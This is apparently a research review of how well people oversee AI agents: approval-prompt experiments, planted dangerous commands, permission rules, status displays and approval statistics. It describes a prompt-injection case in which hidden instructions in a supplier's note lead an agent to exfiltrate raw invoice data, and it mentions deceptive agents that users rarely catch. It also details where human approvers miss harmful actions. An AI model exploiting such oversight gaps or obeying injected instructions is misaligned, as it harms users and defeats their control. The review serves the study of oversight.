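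## Experiments in which people approve or reject an agent's proposed action

Researchers have begun to plant harmful requests among AI agents' proposals and count how many people approve them. Most of these experiments date from 2026. They use approval prompts much like the ones people see every day, so their results apply more directly to the approval of agents' actions than results from cockpits and control rooms do. However, none of the experiments puts anything the participants own at risk.

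### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, in the article announcing that an automated reviewer would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, whom Anthropic describes as developers. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

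Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the reviewer would have allowed. The other figures in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
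| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where it failed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0%, with the reviewer alone, to 89.6%.

With so many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The figure could still be too high or too low for ordinary work. The testers had no code or data of their own in the test environment, and someone who clicked "yes" there might have stopped to read the same command on their own computer. But people are usually more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Keeping the purpose secret was sensible, because testers who expected a dangerous command would have looked for one.

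Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the result could mean either that about one developer in seven reads prompts reliably or that every developer reads about one prompt in seven. A company could assign approvals to the careful developers only if the first is true.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supported a decision about its own product. The vendor recorded the answers, which offers some protection against bias, but the article does not list the dangerous commands. It also does not report what share of harmless commands the testers or the reviewer stopped, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic designed its reviewer to stop irreversible and destructive actions, so it was likely to do well on clearly dangerous commands. The branch deletion would have been a harder test, because the danger depended on what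 the user had meant.

### Whether the testers grew tired

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, although the two figures come from different people because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

Suppose that half the testers are careful and refuse 30% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and refuse 4%. Early in the sessions, the average refusal rate is 17%. If careful testers work slowly and seldom reach a fiftieth prompt, nearly everyone who gets that far is hasty, and the average there is about 5%. The average has fallen by more than two-thirds, even though each tester's own refusal rate has stayed the same.

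Long sessions may also have involved different work, with more repetitive commands. It is less likely that the dangerous commands in long sessions were harder to recognise. The automated reviewer's success rate stayed flat, so they were evidently no harder for a machine to recognise.

An experimenter could separate fatigue from differences between people by giving everyone 60 prompts and randomly assigning the dangerous one to tenth or sixtieth place. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed the same 400 reviewers of agents' code over time and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience. Fatigue is therefore a plausible explanation for at least part of the fall in Anthropic's study, but that study doesn't establish how much.

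### Adding evidence to the prompt

Everyone in Anthropic's study used the same kind of prompt, whereas *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment that varied what the prompt displayed. The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 assigned to each of four displays. After two practice requests, each person judged 12 more, half of them harmful.

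In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

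The simplest display gave a short description of the action. A second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also included the user's original restriction and a chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth, called a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but put the restriction at the top and combined the relevant steps into one statement. For the invoices, the ledger showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer still had to judge whether this broke the restriction.

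| | Short description | Exact details | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Harmless requests approved | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| All decisions correct | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
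| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated confidence was from the truth. A lower score is better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. People with more evidence were therefore better at knowing when they might be wrong, as well as being right more often.

Most of the fall in misses came from adding information, and it is uncertain whether organising that information helped further. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated that the ledger cut approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that people decided faster with the ledger is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of about 5 seconds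 per decision and a range of 0.1 to 11. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each display, perhaps because one sentence is too short to convey such a chain.

The volunteers also received ledger statements that were always correct. In a separate test without participants, the monitoring software that would have to produce these statements detected 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. When the software misses a violation, an operator who sees a confident but incomplete statement might be less likely to catch it than one who sees no statement. The experiment did not test this.

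### Sensitivity and criterion

People who used the ledger also refused more harmless requests (14.2%) than people who had only a short description (8.3%). A display that only made people nervous would also produce fewer misses and more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates the ability to recognise harm from the readiness to refuse.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of danger the person needs before refusing. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

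d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

At an approval step, H is the share of harmful requests refused and F is the share of harmless requests refused. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also uses d′ and c, for an overseer who accepts or rejects recommendations. On its scale, a more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject, so a positive c means a tendency to approve.

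With the short description, people refused 54 of 120 harmful requests (45.0%) and 10 of 120 harmless ones (8.3%). The corresponding z values are −0.13 and −1.38, which give a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 0.75. The same calculation for all four displays gives:

| Display | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
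| Log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with more evidence were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and they also refused more readily. With a d′ of 1.77, ledger users would have missed about 35% of the harmful requests if they had refused only 8.3% of the harmless ones. By this estimate, better discrimination accounts for about 20 of the 31 percentage points by which misses fell, and greater readiness to refuse accounts for the other 11.

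The change in readiness, measured by c, is more certain than the change in d′. If every decision is treated as independent, the 0.52 rise in d′ from the short description to the ledger has a plausible range of about zero to 1.1, and the fall in c has a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The real uncertainty is larger because the 240 decisions for each display came from only 20 people.

Refusing more often was a good strategy in this experiment because half of the requests were harmful. If only 5 in 1,000 requests were harmful, as in the earlier example, the same behaviour would produce about 141 false alarms per 1,000 requests. That would probably make operators more willing to approve, so the ledger's miss rate would probably rise above 24% in ordinary use, though its better sensitivity might remain.

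The pooled counts also hide differences between people, which are hard to measure when each person sees only six harmful requests. Someone who refuses all six has an H of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the usual correction of adding a half to each count, which turns 6 out of 6 into 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. It also recommends estimating sensitivity across several sets of items.

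### Rules that users write in advance

In both experiments, people made each decision when a request appeared. An operator could also decide beforehand, while calm and with no request waiting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) tested whether deciding beforehand gives better protection. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing online that the user was travelling, went beyond those tasks.

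One group answered a prompt for every action. For a second group, an AI model had sorted actions in advance into those that could run automatically and those that needed the person's approval. A third group wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each rule, they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

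| | Prompt for every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time per person, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. Their adjusted rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who answered every prompt (range 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference between rule-writers and automated review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, so assignment to groups was not fully random, but the participants recruited earlier showed a similar pattern.

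The rules offered little protection mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of these. All the actions involving private information were excessive, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Writing rules also did not reliably save time over this single day, though a user who kept the same rules for months would save more.

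It isn't clear why rule-writers approved so much. They may have felt they had already protected themselves. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so this feeling did not indicate how much they blocked.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Someone might be glad of $12 travel insurance they had not requested, and most people in every group allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. But participants had also stated their preferences before the simulated day. Of the excessive actions that rule-writers were asked to approve, 56 matched something the same person had earlier said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of these. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but the experimenter's view of which actions were excessive can't explain why they approved actions they had earlier ruled out.

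The automated-review group provides some evidence on a combination that the cost models left open, in which a machine passes its doubtful cases to a person. The model flagged all seven excessive actions and only three necessary ones, so 70% of this group's prompts concerned excessive actions, compared with 39% for people who saw every action. Participants knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, but they still approved 46% of the excessive ones, so there is no sign that they treated the prompts as warnings. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven excessive actions, but also the airport ride and two harmless deletions. The prompts described the actions in the same neutral words that every group saw, and stating the model's specific doubt might have worked better.

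### What extra time achieves

In the experiment with four displays, people took longer and made fewer mistakes when they had more evidence. Adding the exact details of the agent's proposed action to the short description took about 7 seconds more per decision and cut misses by 12 percentage points. Adding the log took another 15 seconds and cut misses by a further 11 points, while the ledger reduced that extra time by 5 seconds. The exact details therefore prevented the most misses for each second they added.

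Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 requests are harmful, that a false alarm wastes two minutes, and that people perform as they did in the experiment. Using the ledger instead of the short description would add 282 minutes per 1,000 requests and cause 58 more false alarms, which would waste another 116 minutes. It would prevent about 1.5 misses. That is a little over four hours per prevented miss, which is worthwhile to save a database from deletion but not to keep a temporary file from being misplaced.

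These comparisons don't establish that people decide better when they look longer at the same prompt. The volunteers took longer with the log because there was more to read. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each prompt when they saw every action, and their answers give a d′ of about 1.8, as high as with the ledger, where people took 33 seconds. Their task was easier in one respect, because the description of an excessive action usually contained everything they needed to recognise it. People in the automated-review group spent longer, about 12 seconds per prompt, but blocked no more of the excessive actions. They saw a different mixture of prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that a minimum waiting time alone would help.

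Showing people the same display for different lengths of time, as in Lu's traffic experiment, would measure the effect of time directly. Reporting decision times separately for misses and correct refusals would also help. If misses were mostly quick, operators had probably not read the request, but if misses took as long as correct refusals, operators had probably read the request and misunderstood it.

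The timing of requests also affects how long people take to answer each one. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. In one condition they checked the work only at the end, and in the other they also checked at earlier points chosen by a model. With the earlier checks, the average confirmation took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. Total time per task fell from 265 to 229 seconds, mostly because people found errors before the agent had built on them.

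Earlier checks cut the total time most, by about 29%, when the error was near the start of a task, but added 4.5% when it was near the end. The experiment measured time to complete the task correctly, not how many harmful actions people approved. The results support asking people to check at a few well-chosen points early in a task, but not at every step. Because nearly every trial contained an error, they don't show whether people would keep checking if errors were rare.

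scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* summarises a much larger data set, with more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from a browser game. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The summary is of little use for studying timing because it gives no decision times for individual prompts. The number of commands a player completed can't replace them, because the game froze for a few seconds after each error, so a low number could mean either careful reading or frequent mistakes. Miss rates rose towards the end of the runs, possibly because players were rushing to score before time ran out.

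### Why the miss rates differ so much

People missed 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study and far fewer elsewhere.

| Experiment | Share of requests harmful or excessive | Participants' main job | Requests per person | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | Coding | Over 50 in some sessions | 86% |
| Four displays, short description | 50% | Judging requests | 12 | 55% |
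| Four displays, ledger | 50% | Judging requests | 12 | 24% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 39% | Judging requests | 18 | 40% |
| Browser game | About 34% | Judging requests, with a warning about threats | About 10 | About a third |

The number of prompts explains little of this, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% even early in their sessions. Differences in stakes can't explain much either, because nobody in any of these experiments could lose their own data or money. The lack of real consequences may have raised the miss rate in all of them.

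The commands in Anthropic's study were also not especially hard to recognise, if its description of them as clearly dangerous is fair. Players of the browser game missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk. They did much worse when the sign of danger was outside the command itself. They approved `npm run analyze` 65% of the time, although the agent's log just above it showed the code that would send data to an outside server. The game is weak evidence for any particular rate, since anyone could play for fun and scalex.dev says it is not an academic study. But it suggests that many people who are looking for danger can recognise a blatant example within seconds.

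The most likely explanations are the prevalence of harmful requests and the participants' main job. Anthropic's testers were trying to code and had no reason to expect a harmful request. In the other experiments, harmful or excessive requests arrived every few prompts, and judging them was the whole task. Low prevalence and a competing task both led to more misses in laboratory studies, but the experiments with agents differ in both ways at once, so they can't show how much each contributed.

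It is also unclear whether Anthropic's testers failed to recognise the danger or were unwilling to refuse. If they refused 1% of harmless commands, their d′ was about 1.2, almost the same as that of the volunteers who saw a short description. They would then have recognised harm about as well as those volunteers but been far more inclined to approve. If they refused 10% of harmless commands, their d′ was only about 0.2, which is close to guessing. Publishing the number of harmless commands they refused would help settle this.

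Harmful requests may be even harder to recognise when the agent itself is misleading the user. Studies of deliberately deceptive agents, including *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), have found that few people notice the deception.

Anthropic's experiment is the closest match to approvals in everyday coding, because harmful requests were rare and the testers had other work. It lacks real consequences, which a company could supply by planting requests in its employees' work, a kind of test that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. The company could plant one request for each person and randomly choose whether it came with a short description or a fuller account of the consequences. About 200 people in each group would be enough to reliably distinguish a 10% refusal rate from a 20% rate.

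## Experiments in which people watch an agent or review its finished work

An operator who receives an approval request already has some idea of what the agent has been doing, and that idea may be wrong. The experiments on approving or rejecting actions mainly recorded people's decisions. In other experiments, people watched an agent work or checked what it had produced, and researchers measured what the participants noticed and how confident they felt. Most of the agents' mistakes were wrong results, such as a miscalculated total, which do less harm than a deleted branch. But operators rely on the same kind of knowledge, with the same confidence, when they respond to an approval request.

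### Losing track of a running agent

People seldom watch an agent for long. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), eleven of twelve participants said they switched to other work while an agent ran, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to keep up with everything the agent had done.

Even people who stay to watch an agent can lose track of what it is doing. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, gave 14 people a tool for designing agents and had them test their designs on a coffee chain's website. The participants watched closely, but seven lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. One expected one item in the shopping cart and found four. Another had switched off the on-screen previews of the agent's actions and didn't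 notice it adding four croissants. The participants were testing rough prototypes, so users of a finished product may do better, though they would probably watch less closely.

These participants failed at level 1 of situation awareness, perception, because they did not notice what state the agent was in. An operator who thinks the agent is working when it is waiting only loses time. It is more dangerous to believe the agent will stop and ask when it is carrying on, because the operator then thinks they have management by consent when they have management by exception.

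A better status display can help. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 30 people do arithmetic while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet, with two deliberate errors in each column. In one condition, participants had only an ordinary chat window. In the second, they also had a small text summary that stayed on the screen. In the third, they had Sidekick, a display that changed from green through yellow and orange to red as the agent's errors accumulated, and summarised the agent's work when people returned to it.

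On average, 2.5 errors remained in the spreadsheet with the chat window, 2.3 with the text summary and 1.3 with Sidekick. People using Sidekick did not spend significantly more time watching the agent. The text summary helped little, perhaps because people had to stop calculating to read it. One participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Sidekick also paused the agent when the display turned red, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the pause or the summaries.

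A second AI model chose the colours by comparing the screen before and after each action with what the user or the agent was trying to achieve. This helps detect an agent that is stuck or has clicked the wrong thing. But if the agent set out to delete branches on the team's server and succeeded, the display could well stay green.

Participants earned 3 points for a correct entry and lost 12 for a wrong one. In pilot tests, they overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller and were reluctant to use the agent when it was larger. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an operator who bears little of the loss has little reason to check.

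### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether a supervisor can protect an agent from "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares a customer's data. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. The 16 websites each contained a different dark pattern. Participants showed approval by letting the recording run and objected by skipping the task.

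In Tang and colleagues' figures, the share of people who avoided the manipulation was higher when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, lower in two, and the same in four, where everyone avoided it in both conditions. These figures don't fully support the paper's claim that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 tasks. Some of the improvements were large. Only 33% of people working alone changed a harmful default setting, while 80% avoided it when supervising Operator.

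The agent deserves part of the credit, because the comparison was with people working alone. When the researchers had tested Operator by itself, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Averaging their results for these two sets of tasks gives:

| Tasks | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 in which Operator alone avoided the manipulation | 90% | 98% |
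| 5 in which Operator alone stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

The second row is closer to an approval step. If the recordings followed the same pattern as the earlier tests, supervision helped in these tasks too, but nearly half the attempts still failed where the agent left the decision to the person. Each task had only about eleven participants per condition, so the averages are rough.

Watching an agent can therefore help people avoid manipulation, though perhaps not by making them better at recognising it. Participants often objected as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Skipping a task counted as avoiding the manipulation, so someone who skipped every task would have had a perfect score. In signal detection terms, supervisors may mainly have needed less evidence before refusing.

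If anything, they were slightly less aware of the manipulations when supervising, and reported noticing none in 66% of those tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab the agent selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones". Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. It is a level 1 failure in awareness of the wider environment, since people could have seen the rest of the page but didn't look at it. Thirteen participants also had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which is a level 2 problem. An operator in the branch case could make the same mistake by examining each branch on the agent's list without asking why the list came from the server.

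### Checking code that passes its tests

People who review finished work don't have to keep up with an agent as it works. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that automatic checks revealed, and in the last two it had a defect that those checks could not detect. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions, and let them read, test and change the code for as long as they liked.

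Participants resolved the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The researchers traced how far each person's checking went:

| How the check ended | Tasks |
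|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory automatic checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not in a way that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Resolved it in another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

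In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced a result that would have shown something was wrong. These were mostly level 1 failures, although the faulty code was on the screen, so some participants may have read the right line without understanding it. Another five had the evidence but didn't recognise it, which is clearly a level 2 failure. The remaining four had the awareness they needed, because they recognised the defect, but they failed to repair it.

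These people did something beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so most of them would have looked conscientious in a log of their activity.

### Confidence without detection

People who missed the hidden defects were usually confident that the code met all the requirements, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Sending every task with a confidence rating of 3 or lower to a second reviewer would have caught only nine of the 43. Average confidence was almost as high after failures as after successes.

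Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. The ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 when participants resolved the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. Sixteen participants resolved one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing the same person's answers, because people use rating scales differently. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

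After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. In the second half of the session they resolved 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, mostly because they targeted their tests better and interpreted the results better. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.2 to 4.1. Feedback therefore seems to have improved what people did without making them better at judging when they had done enough. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

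Tasks in which people resolved the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Timing ran until participants submitted their work, and anyone who found a defect also needed time to correct the code and test it again, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped the others succeed. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they resolved the defect and 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading and thinking, but they would also have stopped typing while the agent rewrote the code. To estimate how long the judgement itself takes, researchers would have to record when each person first noticed the problem.

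### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) when the task immediately before had a visible defect, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. The difference persisted when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks. They suggest that the failure briefly renewed people's attention and that one success was enough to weaken it again.

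They call the finding suggestive, and caution is warranted because the second group had only six people. Also, people who met the hidden defect before the visible failure in the same half of the session resolved about 39%. If a failure made people alert and the effect then wore off, the second group should have returned to roughly that level. Its fall to 9% suggests that chance, or differences between the participants, contributed.

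If the effect is real, a harmful request planted among an operator's ordinary approvals, as has been proposed, might sharpen attention only for the next request or two. A company would then have to plant many such requests to keep people alert.

### A clearer account of what the agent did

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to help people find errors by improving the agent's record of its work. Their three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Its standard display shows a long text log of the agent's actions beside screenshots.

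In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to an order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Both are level 1 failures because people overlooked a relevant fact that was available to them.

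The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some of the gap may reflect how difficult the tasks were. People often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a level 2 failure, in which someone follows the steps but doesn't realise that one of them went wrong. Grigorev, who lost his database, had also found his agent's reason for the destructive command logical.

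For the third study, the researchers made a new display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the second and third rows below follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

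| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements correct | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People using the new display caught no more errors, and their slight gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. Those who caught an error did so about 41 seconds sooner, but with so few participants this could be chance. The evidence that people felt more confident with the new display when they missed an error is a little stronger, but it barely rules out no change.

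Confidence may have risen because the new summaries followed the agent's own account. The researchers wrote them by hand, and if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement. In the approval experiment with the ledger, by contrast, the statements were always correct, and people given more evidence became better at knowing when they themselves might be wrong. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but they suggest that a summary helps most when its facts don't depend on the agent being right, as when a program looks up branch authors in git.

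### When the agent should ask

These failures are also relevant to when an agent should stop and ask. Before the experiment described earlier, *When Should Users Check?* observed eight people dealing with agents' mistakes and found a common sequence. People checked whether the result looked right, diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning, corrected the first wrong step, and had the agent redo the work from there. The paper uses this sequence in a model that chooses the checks that minimize expected total time.

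Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The model gives:

expected time = time to confirm at j + expected cost of errors + expected time for the rest of the task

expected cost of errors = sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of (chance that m is the first error) × (time to inspect steps i + 1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo steps m to j)

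A program starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from every earlier step.

For example, an agent that takes ten 20-second steps and gets each one right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing all ten correctly. If the first error is at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes three minutes. With a check after step 5, it has to redo four steps, which takes 80 seconds. If the first error is at step 9, the check after step 5 finds nothing and only adds to the total time. The experiment's results for early and late errors followed this pattern.

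The model's checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them to a single check at the end. Seven preferred the single check. The experiment didn't compare the model's checks with a confirmation prompt before every action.

Grouping steps might also help people catch harmful actions, though the experiment did not test this. If 5 in 1,000 actions are harmful and occur independently, about 10% of checks that each cover 20 actions will include a harmful one. People miss targets less often when targets are more common, so they might search these groups more carefully than they would 20 separate prompts. But they would have more to read at each check, and they would have to approve the actions before the agent takes them, because checking after a deletion is too late.

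In the model, the user's check is always right, and everything before an approved check counts as correct. In the preliminary study, however, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Three of these were in a cooking game, where people saw an unexpected result but expected the agent to correct it later. This was a failure at level 3, predicting what the agent would do. If it happened at a scheduled check, the faulty steps would count as verified, and later searches for the cause would start after them.

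The model also counts only time as a loss, and it assumes that the agent can redo any step. It therefore doesn't cover deleting a branch that has no other copy, which no amount of time will restore. The researchers suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Their schedule would then supplement approval prompts for dangerous actions.

An agent could instead pause whenever it reaches a choice that depends on the user's preferences. People who tried such an agent in *Morae* (2025) rated their awareness of its results at an average of 6.4, versus 4.6 for OpenAI's Operator. *Morae* also gave spoken feedback after every step, so the pauses may not have caused the difference. Participants rated their own awareness, so asking them SAGAT questions at each pause would be a stronger test.

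## Usage records and interviews from agents in daily use

People who use agents daily can lose their own work, unlike the participants in the experiments. The software often records what they approve, refuse and interrupt. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they don't show what people understood at the time. Interviews and surveys add the reasons people remember.

### How often users say yes

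Most of the published figures on approvals come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August Anthropic put the figure at 97% and published several others with it:

| What users did | How often |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan | 39% of plans |
| Started with permission prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
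| Wrote a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active terminal users |
| Ever switched prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |

The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw. Many users had reduced the number of prompts, often with very broad rules, such as one that let the agent run any Python program. A Python program can issue the same git command as in the branch case, so an operator with such a rule might never be asked to approve it.

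Between the two reports, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The spread of allow-rules should have raised the refusal rate, because users mostly write them for commands they would approve anyway. If a user refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts and a new rule removes 500 harmless ones, the rate doubles from 3% to 6%. Anthropic gives no sampling period or counting method for either figure, so the comparison is rough.

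Soon afterwards, human approval stopped being the default for many users. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans started with automated review unless the user had set a different default. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to switch them the following month. In late October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists automated review as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and VS Code, from version 2.1.283 onwards. Future approval rates will therefore come largely from people who chose to keep the prompts, and won't be comparable with the 97%.

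### Thirty refusals in a thousand requests

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click by reflex. It may well be right, but the rate alone can't establish this. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful and that three operators each refuse 30:

| Operator | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 25 of 995 | 97% | 0% |
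| B | 2 of 5 | 28 of 995 | 97% | 60% |
| C | 0 of 5 | 30 of 995 | 97% | 100% |

Operators A and C have the same totals in their logs, although A is excellent and C provides no protection. Someone who picked the 30 at random would have an 86% chance of missing all five harmful actions.

When harmful requests outnumber refusals, you can tell from the approval rate that the operator approved some harmful ones. If 50 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, an operator who refused only 30 must have approved at least 20 harmful ones. If only 5 were harmful, the operator could have refused them all, so someone has to examine the approved actions afterwards. A small random check isn't enough, because even if operator C approved all five, an auditor who examined 100 of the 970 approvals would find none of them 58% of the time. Auditors would do better to concentrate on irreversible actions.

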